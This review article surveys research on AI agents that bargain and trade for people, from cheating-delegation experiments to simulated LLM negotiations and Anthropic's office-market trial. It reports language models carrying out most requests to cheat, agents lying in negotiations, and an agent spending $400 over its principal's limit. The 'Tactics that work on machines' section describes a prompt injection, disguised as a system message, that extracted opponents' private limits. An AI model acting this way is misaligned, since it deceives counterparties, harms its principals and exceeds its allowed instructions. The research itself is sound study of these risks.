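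A further experiment taxed people's real earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. People told machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. The language models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, still well above the rate for human agents. Adding an explicit ban to the user's own instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty reduced it much less. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

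### Interface, game or agent?

Köbis and colleagues assigned the methods at random and kept the task the same, so the method must have caused the difference between 75% honesty with rules and 15% with a dial. But the method does not explain why delegation increased cooperation in one laboratory and cheating in another, since writing rules in advance made people less honest about dice and programming a car in advance made them more considerate. In the common-fund game, people who picked a ready-made agent did about as well as people who set rules. When Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls, people preferred the dishonest ones.

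The game probably matters more. A false report of a die roll costs only the experimenters money, while an agent that contributes nothing to the common fund may ruin its own principal. Earlier research on human agents fits this pattern. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment in which principals who hired someone to decide how much money to give away chose the agents who gave least. In other experiments, people designed more selfish agents for negotiation and trade.

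The drivers in de Melo's experiments faced a true social dilemma and could have earned more by being selfish, so self-interest is not the whole explanation. Their choices affected another player, which may have made them think of fairness. Giving such drivers a dial that runs from consideration for others to personal gain would test this directly. If they then became selfish, vague instructions would be a danger in social dilemmas too.

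Whether the agent is a person or a language model seems to have little effect on what principals ask for, but a large effect on what gets done. If a quarter of principals ask for a lie and most human agents refuse, the refusals prevent much of the harm. Language models that comply remove that protection, even if their principals are no more dishonest.

Agents also change how the other side behaves. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that people offered less when a language model decided for the other player, according to *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). Researchers call people's lower willingness to cooperate with machines the "machine penalty". *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* finds that language-model agents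 can overcome it by being fair, but not by being selfish or altruistic. A person who delegates may therefore get worse treatment even if the agent plays exactly as they would have.

### People, language models and a purpose-built program

Bargaining experiments test whether agents can both find deals and divide money. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a three-player trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another. The others may accept, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random to trade. Players keep whatever value they gain.

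Suppose a blue chip is worth 60 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades five blue chips for seven green ones, the first gains 50 cents and the second gains $1. The first player would lose 50 cents by trading five for five, and so should refuse, even though that trade looks fairer. Players who insist on equal numbers of chips will therefore miss some deals that would benefit both sides.

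Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three, then had language models and a purpose-built "Bayesian" program play games with the same starting positions. The program starts with every value that its opponents might place on their chips and discards those that their decisions rule out. For example, if an opponent refuses to trade five blue chips for five green ones, the program discards any value below 50 cents for that player's blue chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance of a refusal.

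In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible surplus and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42–45% across the versions, and the Bayesian program did best, with 74–80%. Both language models date from 2024.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips, and many wrote afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. This used up chips that they could have traded for more later. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave and had many offers refused, but it still found the most valuable trades.

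Each group contained only one kind of player: people, language models or the program. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a generous language model meets a demanding opponent. Qian and colleagues expect that such an opponent could exploit the model. A user whose agent gives chips away might lose money even though the agent's average result against copies of itself looks as good as a person's.

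### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study how much control people should hand over. 243 people played three games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on every turn whether to use the help. Nobody could see whether an opponent was using AI.

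| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players who would choose it for another game** | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| **Players who used it for at least one offer** | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| **Change in the group's share of the possible surplus, compared with no AI** | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| **Joint gain per trade from offers made with AI** | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| **Joint gain per trade from offers made without AI** | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

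The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Groups did best with the delegate, but more than twice as many people preferred the adviser. One of them explained, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues suggest that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can overrule it. The instructions also did not mention that the AI traded well, so players had little reason to trust it with the whole decision. Similarly, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that most people who had used an agent in the game with the common fund would rather play for themselves the next time, though fewer felt this way if they had customised their agent.

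The delegate's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In a single comparison, a difference as large as 8.4 points would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100. But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with no AI, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show such a difference by chance. After correcting for this, they put the figure at 10 in 100, above the usual limit of 5. The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways.

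The size of the gain is another reason to suspect some luck. Groups with access to a delegate gained 8.4 points, although they used it for just under half of their offers. In simulations, groups made up entirely of AI players did only 5.8 points better than people.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's success to the absence of what they call a "human filter". The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. People with an adviser, by contrast, changed 29% of the offers it wrote at their request, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. People with a coach changed their offers after only 31% of its comments, and kept 96% of their draft decisions to accept or refuse.

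The completed trades only partly fit this explanation. The 158 accepted offers made with the adviser's help were worth nearly as much on average as the delegate's 160. Most of the difference between the two kinds of game comes from offers that people made without AI, which brought a joint gain of $3.11 per trade in games with a delegate and $2.68 in games with an adviser.

Delegation may have a positive externality, a benefit to people who had no part in the decision to delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everybody. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained an average of 21.8% of their group's possible surplus, compared with 20.1% for players who used it and 17.9% for people in groups without AI. The extra gain for non-users is also not statistically significant after correction.

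Players who ignored the adviser did slightly worse than people in groups without AI. If good offers by AI helped bystanders, these players should have benefited too, because the adviser's offers were about as good and as common as the delegate's. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the non-users in games with a delegate were good bargainers who preferred to play by hand. An experiment that assigned delegates to only some players in each group could show whether they are right.

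Timing may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. A player with an adviser or coach had to read the response and act on it in the time left, while a delegate made its move directly. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the user has a short time to veto a move before the delegate makes it. This would let the user keep some control, but a user who checked every move would lose much of the benefit.

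### Bargaining against an AI with a person behind it

The traders in the chip game did not know when they were dealing with AI, but Fu and colleagues told their participants that they were, and varied whether anyone would benefit from the AI's earnings. The 78 participants, at the University of Osaka, each played ten rounds of a bargaining game over 100 points. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the second player makes a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. Each delay cuts the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

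If both players cared only about points, they could work backward from the last stage. There, the first player would keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60, which is also worth 36 after one delay, and would keep 40, worth 16. Knowing this, the first player could open with an offer of 16. Only 2 of the 390 opening offers that people made were that low.

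Participants faced another person, the language model GPT-5.4, or the same model under a different payment rule. Under that rule, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against somebody else instead of their own earnings. The researchers did not point out that points given to the AI might therefore go to another participant, but people could work it out.

| | Against a person | Against an AI | Against an AI whose earnings may go to a person |
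|---|---|---|---|
| **Average opening offer by people** | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| **Equal splits among 130 opening offers** | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| **Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted** | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| **Rounds that ended with no deal** | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered less to an AI than to a person, as in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, whether or not a person could benefit from the AI's earnings. But this possibility did affect how people responded to offers. They refused 18 unequal offers when no person could benefit, and only 3 when one could. The AI's opening offer was 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, so people were nearly always judging the same offer.

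Self-interest does not easily explain that drop. Under the second rule, participants' own points counted only half the time, so they had less to lose by refusing an unfair offer. Apparently, people did not want to take money from another participant. But each version had only 26 participants, each answering about five opening offers, so a few stubborn people could have made many of the 18 refusals.

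In other experiments, people have been more generous when a human would benefit. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that, in a game where one player decides how much to give, people were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings as when they had no information about who would. In bargaining, an opening offer also depends partly on a guess about what the other side will accept, and Fu and colleagues think the first player's strong position left less room for generosity. Many participants also said the payment rule had little influence on them.

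Studies disagree on whether people are more likely to reject unfair offers from an AI than from a person. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. In their own experiment, they found no overall difference, but in the last five rounds participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from other people than from the AI. Participants also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the AI. One possible reason is that people see a low offer as a deliberate slight when it comes from a person but not when it comes from a machine.

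An AI agent in a real market nearly always has a principal who keeps the proceeds, so an AI opponent whose earnings go to no one is less realistic than one that earns money for somebody. But the principal in a real market may be a large company, and people may care less about a company's profits than about another student's payment. If they do, a small seller could benefit from making clear that its agent works for a person.

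### Small stakes and short games

The evidence that a dial encourages cheating is stronger than the evidence that delegates help bystanders, because Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned who got the dial, while players in the chip game chose whether to delegate. Random assignment separates the effect of an agent from the habits of the people who choose to use one.

The stakes were tiny by commercial standards. Full cheating on the die rolls brought an extra 25 cents, and the bonus in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues averaged $4.50 for about an hour's play. A company negotiating a supply contract has more to gain from a lie and more to lose if someone discovers it, so its instructions could be more or less honest than the participants' were. It also has to deal with its suppliers again. The small, even trades that people favoured in the chip game gave up some of the possible gains, but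 in a long business relationship they might build trust that is worth more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

People who use an agent for months may also change their minds about it. Participants encountered the delegate in only one game, too briefly to learn much about how well it performs. If it kept earning more than they could, some might switch to it from the adviser they preferred, then switch back after a single bad mistake. Opponents could learn too, since people who know that a language model always opens with 40 points out of 100 can plan around it.

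It is even harder to reproduce a market in which everyone has an agent and most decisions go through one. In the games with a delegate, every player had access to the same model, but people made about half of the offers themselves. In an experimental marketplace that Qian and colleagues cite, people wrote instructions for agents that did all the bargaining. The results varied more than when people bargained in person, so the agents did not level out the differences between the people they represented.

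## Simulated negotiations between language-model agents

Researchers can simulate a market in which agents make every decision, which would be hard to stage with people present. They give language models the roles of buyer and seller, let them bargain in writing, and repeat the exercise thousands of times. Nothing is actually traded, and often the only people involved are the researchers who wrote the instructions.

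### Private limits and many pairings

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had agents bargain over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each seller had a private minimum price *s* and each buyer a private maximum *b*. If they agreed on a price *p*, the seller's share of the surplus was

(*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

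and the buyer got the rest. For the bicycle in the earlier example, with limits of $40 and $70, a price of $61 gives the seller 21/30, or 70%.

The researchers drew the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum at random and chose 600 bargains. In 400, the buyer could pay more than the seller's minimum. In the other 200, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no sale. Neither agent knew which kind of bargain it was in. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could write whatever they liked, but a price counted as an offer only if the agent submitted it with a separate command. This rule was needed because a remark such as "I could maybe see $55" may or may not be an offer, and a program cannot score a deal reliably without knowing which.

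Five models took part: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played both roles against every model, including a copy of itself. That makes 25 pairings, and each pairing went through the same 600 bargains, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December on a Yale study of "five leading models". The university and the numbers match this one, but by then these models were no longer leading, since they all date from 2025.

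Bergemann and colleagues rank the models by the share of the surplus an agent wins multiplied by the share of possible deals it completes. The table applies the results for three of the sellers to the bicycle, where each sale creates a surplus of $30.

| Seller's agent | Sales completed | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 95.6% | $22.10 | $6.60 | $28.70 |
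| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.7% | $20.00 | $7.50 | $27.50 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 95.2% | $16.50 | $12.10 | $28.60 |

A seller would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4.1 as its agent, because it brings in $3.50 more per attempted sale. But the buyer gets $4.60 less, so the two sides together get $1.10 less, because more sales fall through. In the terms of negotiation research, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than GPT-4.1 at value claiming (getting more for its own side) but worse at value creation (increasing the total for both sides).

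### Opening high and still closing

A seller can open high without losing sales if it then concedes quickly. On average, o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. For the bicycle, that means asking about $122 instead of about $80. In each later round, o3 gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its minimum, faster than any other seller. From $122, it would drop to about $77 and then to about $57, which a buyer with a $70 limit could accept. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

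Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer, conceding 67% of its remaining room in each round and winning only 24.3% of the surplus. Despite conceding so much, it completed the smallest share of purchases of any buyer, 86.4%. Bergemann and colleagues link the lost sales to its tendency to end negotiations early.

The evidence that opening high causes good results is weak, because it comes from five models that differ in many other ways. The study did not test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would do better if instructed to bargain like o3. The instructions for all five models also recommended aggressive opening offers, so the study shows how well they followed that advice, not how they bargain without it.

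Equally skilled agents did not always divide the surplus equally. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 48.5% of the surplus. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got only 32.3%, perhaps because the seller names the first price and o3 makes more of that advantage. If both sides start with DeepSeek-V3 and only the buyer switches to o3, the buyer's share rises from 48.5% to 61.8%. If the seller then switches too, the buyer's share falls to 32.3%, which is less than when both used the weaker model.

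Training can also raise an agent's share of the surplus while reducing the number of deals it completes, or do the opposite. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Alibaba's small Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of another model's bargaining. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they completed fewer deals. The researchers then had the models practise against GPT-4.1 and rewarded good results. The models then completed more deals but lost part of the gain in their share. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned mainly to close deals.

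### Creating value when there is more than price

When a deal covers more than price, its terms can change the total value to both sides as well as how they divide it. Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate must settle where the candidate works and when the job starts. Working from home is worth 60 points to the candidate, and a late start is worth 20. Having the candidate in the office is worth 20 points to the recruiter, and an early start is worth 60. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 40 points. If the candidate works from home and starts early, each gets 60. If the recruiter wins both issues, the recruiter gets 80 points but the candidate gets none, so the total falls from 120 to 80.

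Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested both kinds of bargain in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). More than 250 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. They practised with the sale of a used lamp and, later, an apartment lease. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions or from chance. The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, their speed and the impression they left on the other side.

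MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent, "The Art of the Deal", that was told only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself, although many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at both creating and claiming value.

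The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each agent's instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warmer agents reached more deals in every kind of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points for themselves. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

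These findings are compatible. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its deals and takes 45 points out of 100 each time, while a ruthless one closes 60% and takes 60. The warm agent earns less per deal but averages 40.5 points across all negotiations, compared with 36 for the ruthless agent. Its opponents average 49.5 points, compared with 24 for the ruthless agent's opponents. Comparing only completed deals may also overstate how well ruthless agents do, because it leaves out the opponents least willing to accept poor terms.

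The effect of warmth is less certain than the size of the competition suggests. People chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. Vaccaro and colleagues adjusted only for dominance. A test that changed only the tone of one set of instructions would be more convincing. The organisers also explicitly told all the agents that they could walk away, which probably made ruthlessness riskier. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with bad treatment.

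### Tactics that work on machines

Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, used a trick that would hardly work on a person. In a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation, it asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer "will not be visible to me". Many agents complied. When one of them later offered less than it had revealed it would accept, Inject+Voss replied with a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss, "How am I supposed to do that?"

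Prompt injection means getting a model to treat an opponent's text as an instruction. It undermines the assumption behind all these simulations that each side's limit is private. If a buyer's agent reveals that it can pay $70 for the bicycle, the seller can hold out for nearly all of the $30 surplus. The tactic also made other agents dislike dealing with Inject+Voss. Their ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents on that measure, which lowered its overall ranking. A company that meets its opponent only once may not care about such ratings.

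The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before it bargained. Its instructions were to work through its goals, the value of each issue, the point at which it should walk away, and what the other side probably wanted, and to keep these notes from its opponent. It earned the most points in the lease and job negotiations, created more value than about 99% of the agents, and left the second-best impression. Preparing gave it a large advantage over other copies of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length unless instructed to. Many newer models do so automatically, so the same instructions would probably help them less.

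### Models against business students

*Advancing AI Negotiations* compared agents only with other agents in its main analysis. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also tested people, using exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. In one exercise, a negotiation over several terms of a job offer, 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87.4% of the highest possible total. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%.

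The researchers then gave each model a helper program that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, about the level of the students, while GPT-5 improved by only one point. The weaker models may therefore have lacked the habit of checking what the other side values, more than the ability to use that information.

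An agent that does well with its own copies may still lose to an outsider, as Qian and colleagues warned about the generous language models in their chip-trading game. *PieArena* also paired students with GPT-5, which won 60.3% of the surplus in 68 negotiations over the price of a property. GPT-5 was always the buyer, though, so some of its advantage may have come from that role.

In 40 negotiations over a job offer, students and GPT-5 took turns in each role. The students won 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had just had extra coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the helper program. These 108 sessions suggest that by 2025 a good model could negotiate about as well as people with some training, though the students were doing coursework and not spending their own money.

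Language models also judged how often the agents lied. In negotiations between different models, the lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was more common when only price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in haggling over price. *PieArena* suggests this is because a seller who argues only about price relies on claims the buyer cannot check, such as a better offer from someone else.

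Agents that lied more than their opponents won slightly more of the surplus, as did agents whose reputations another model rated as worse. For a typical gap in lying or reputation between agents, the difference was about two percentage points. Companies that negotiate with each other every month might not find that gain worth a poor reputation.

### A bargain with a known solution

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a problem whose equilibrium game theorists had already worked out, because comparing models with each other or with students does not show how much better an agent could have done. A shop orders goods from a manufacturer. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells in the shop for 60. The shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the manufacturer thinks the two equally likely. They must agree on a quantity, which determines the size of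 the surplus, and a total payment, which divides it.

Liang and Xu had each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with copies of itself. They ran each of 16 versions of a bargaining problem 15 times per model, for 2,160 negotiations in all, and sorted the models into three tiers by capability.

| | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Same, after charging for delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
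|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top tier** | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Middle tier** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Bottom tier** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **Equilibrium** | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

Better models found better contracts but took longer to reach them. Each side has a discount factor that makes later deals worth less. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff agreed in the third round keeps 81% of its value (0.9 × 0.9), and with a factor of 0.4 it keeps 16%. Once Liang and Xu include this discount, the top tier of models has no advantage.

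The cost reflects the rules of the game more than the losses companies should expect. Two programs can exchange three rounds of offers in seconds, and few companies would lose a third of a deal's value in that time. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The figures would be more realistic if a manager had to approve each round.

The discount factors affected the split of the surplus far more than anything else that varied within these self-play negotiations, because an agent that loses little by waiting can hold out for more. A principal can exploit this through strategic delegation. For example, a shop that needs its goods urgently can instruct its agent to bargain as if it could wait forever. This usually works only if the other side knows the instruction. In these simulations each agent knew the other's discount factor, but a real manufacturer would see only that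 the shop's agent was refusing offers.

The split of the surplus also varied by developer. When models bargained with their own copies, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model reached 98.7% of the possible surplus with a copy of itself, but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from the other two companies.

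### What a weaker agent costs its principal

*The Automated but Risky Game* studied negotiations between unequally capable agents in consumer markets. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was as good as the seller's, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These two losses can be the same amount of money, because the first is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of the profit. If an item costs the seller $86 and normally sells for $100, a $2 price cut lowers the price by 2% and the profit by about 14%.

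These losses are only transfers from one side to the other. An agent makes a more serious mistake when it accepts a deal its principal should have refused. In one negotiation from the same study, a buyer instructed its agent to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone, saving $100 on the list price but overspending its instructions by $400.

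A strong opponent can make an agent more likely to accept a deal at a loss. In the 200 bargains that Bergemann and colleagues set up so that no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time when the buyer was o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Averaged over all opponents, their rates were 2.3% and 1.9%. Suppose a seller needs at least $60 for a bicycle worth $50 to the buyer, and the seller's agent accepts $45. The buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so the deal leaves them $10 worse off in total.

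In the supply-chain study, a contract could lose money for one side and still create a large total surplus. If the goods cost the manufacturer $2,400 to make and bring the shop $4,500, the surplus is $2,100 whatever the shop pays. At a price of $2,200, the manufacturer loses $200 and the shop gains $2,300. The bottom tier could therefore reach 91% of the possible surplus while accepting loss-making contracts in nearly a fifth of its negotiations.

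The agents in both studies had instructions not to accept such deals. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on the profit from every contract before it becomes binding. Software outside the model can compare two numbers regardless of pressure in the negotiation, and would also have stopped the iPhone purchase. The check would not help a seller whose minimum for a bicycle was $40 and whose agent accepted $41.

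### Whether the rankings hold

Some models' bargaining rankings changed with their role, the number of issues or the addition of a helper program. In the Yale study, o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second both as buyers and as sellers, but the order of the other three models changed. DeepSeek-V3 was third among the buyers and last among the sellers. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 was clearly ahead when only price was at stake, but several models were too close to rank when there were more issues. In those negotiations with more issues, adding the helper program moved Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth place to seventh out of 13.

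Some scores also reflect problems that have little to do with bargaining. About a third of the final reports that Claude Opus 4.5 submitted in *PieArena* were invalid, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct contract, an error that a trading platform could fix with a few lines of code.

Instructions matter as well, though studies differ on how much. Every agent in the MIT competition used the same model, so the gap between the winner and the worst agents came from their instructions. But when Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) re-ran a market for books dozens of times in simulation with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the agents' results more than the instructions did. Both findings can be right, because the instructions probably varied less in *Project Swap*, where one research team wrote a few alternative sets. The entrants at MIT had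 days to refine theirs, and some found ways to trick their opponents.

The format of a negotiation can change the share each side gets. When Liang and Xu had copies of GPT-5-mini negotiate by exchanging numbers without messages, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which suggests that something in the messages had been helping the seller.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra kept the model fixed and varied the people instructing it. According to Liang and Xu's summary, differences between people carried over into their agents' results and grew. An agent may not make up for its principal's poor negotiating skills, because it cannot press for something the principal never thought to ask for. The benchmarks give every agent the same professionally written instructions, so they do not measure this source of inequality.

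Agents may also adapt less than the people they replace. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four models with people negotiating the sale of a house, where the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. It also tested situations in which one side had more power. People adjusted to their position and to what they learned about the other side. The models tended to open at the extremes of the possible range and aim for fixed points, whether their position was strong or weak. These simulations rarely give an opponent the chance to learn and exploit such habits. In the MIT competition, for instance, each negotiation was a single encounter.

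Developers also replace models faster than researchers can publish. On *PieArena*'s test of accurate calculation, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. The top-tier models in the supply-chain study no longer made the kind of mistakes that cost sellers money in the Yale study, although they played a different game and had no stronger opponent pressing them into such mistakes. Results that depend on arithmetic or on following instructions will probably improve with newer models. There is less reason to expect improvement in how agents divide the surplus, because two agents that both get better at claiming value still have the same $30 to divide.

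The goods and users in these simulations are invented. A seller's agent receives its principal's minimum price as an exact number, so researchers can measure to the cent how well it did. A person selling a bicycle may have only a rough idea of what they would accept, and may change their mind when they see the offer or learn that the buyer is a neighbour. Their agent has to work out what they want before it can bargain, and simulations that supply the answer in advance don't test this.

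## Trials in which agents traded for real people

Anthropic tested this in two trials, in which agents traded its employees' belongings after only a short conversation with each employee. The trials are also an early test of a prediction about how cheap agents will affect markets.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and writing contracts. Suppose the seller and buyer of the bicycle, who could share a surplus of $30, would each need an hour to find each other and haggle, and each values an hour at $20. The sale would take $40 worth of their time, so it isn't worthwhile. If agents can do the work for a few cents, the sale goes ahead and the buyer and seller together gain nearly all of the $30.

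Agents that save people effort can also cause congestion. When a cover letter took an evening to write, people could send only a limited number. Shahidi and colleagues note that many firms now report several times as many job applications as in earlier years, and it has become harder to pick the right person. Each applicant gains a little by applying more widely, but employers have to read all the applications.

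It is also unclear who would get the gains. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that providers may offer a limited agent for free and a better one to paying customers. But software costs almost nothing to copy, and an agent could give someone who buys a house once a decade the bargaining experience of a professional. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also expect more coordination and more inequality, and they identify a risk to the economy as a whole.

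### The office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic adjusted for what they bought and sold and paid out afterwards as a gift card.

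The agents traded on Slack, the office messaging service. A program called on them in random order, and on its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary language and never checked back with their users.

Anthropic ran four separate copies of this market with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus market counted, and nobody knew which market that was until after a survey.

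In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

This only loosely supports the prediction about transaction costs. Few people would spend an evening looking for a buyer for 19 ping-pong balls, so some of these deals probably wouldn't have happened without agents. But there was no comparison market in which the same people haggled for themselves, and giving everyone $100 to spend encouraged trade. The trial could not test for congestion, because agents had to take turns and none could send a hundred offers at once.

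### What a stronger model was worth

The two mixed markets show what difference the model made. The last column of the table below gives the probability of an effect at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Odds by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Share of listed items sold** | 6.6 points higher | 6 in 100 |
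| **Price of an item when selling** | $2.68 higher | 3 in 100 |
| **Price of an item when buying** | $2.45 lower | 1 or 2 in 100 |

To estimate the model's effect on deals, Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. Someone who drew Haiku in one and Opus in the other had the same belongings and instructions in both. Comparing Opus users with different people who had Haiku could mislead, because a person with a desirable bicycle will probably sell it whichever model they have. People took part in an average of 5.7 deals per market across all four markets, so a difference of two deals is large.

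Opus users' extra deals may have come at other people's expense. If an Opus agent and a Haiku agent both want the snowboard and the Opus agent gets it, one user gains a deal and the other loses one, but the market's total stays the same. The totals fit this explanation. The real market, where everybody had Opus, closed 186 deals. The other three closed 596, or about 199 each, although two of them included Haiku agents.

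To measure how the agents' models affected prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets. The calculation includes all 782 sales, but the useful information comes from the 161 items that sold in at least two markets. It estimates a typical price for each item, adjusts for general differences between the markets, and then estimates how much the seller's model and the buyer's model each raise or lower the price. The table applies the results to an item that would sell for $12, the median price, if both sides had Haiku.

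| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | $12.00 | $9.55 |
| **Seller has Opus** | $14.68 | $12.23 |

Either side gains by switching to Opus, and the other side loses exactly as much. If both switch, the price changes by 23 cents. As in the simulated contests between unequal agents, a better agent mostly moved money from one principal to the other. If better models cost more, both sides could pay for an advantage that cancels out. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having, though it has published the data and the full calculations.

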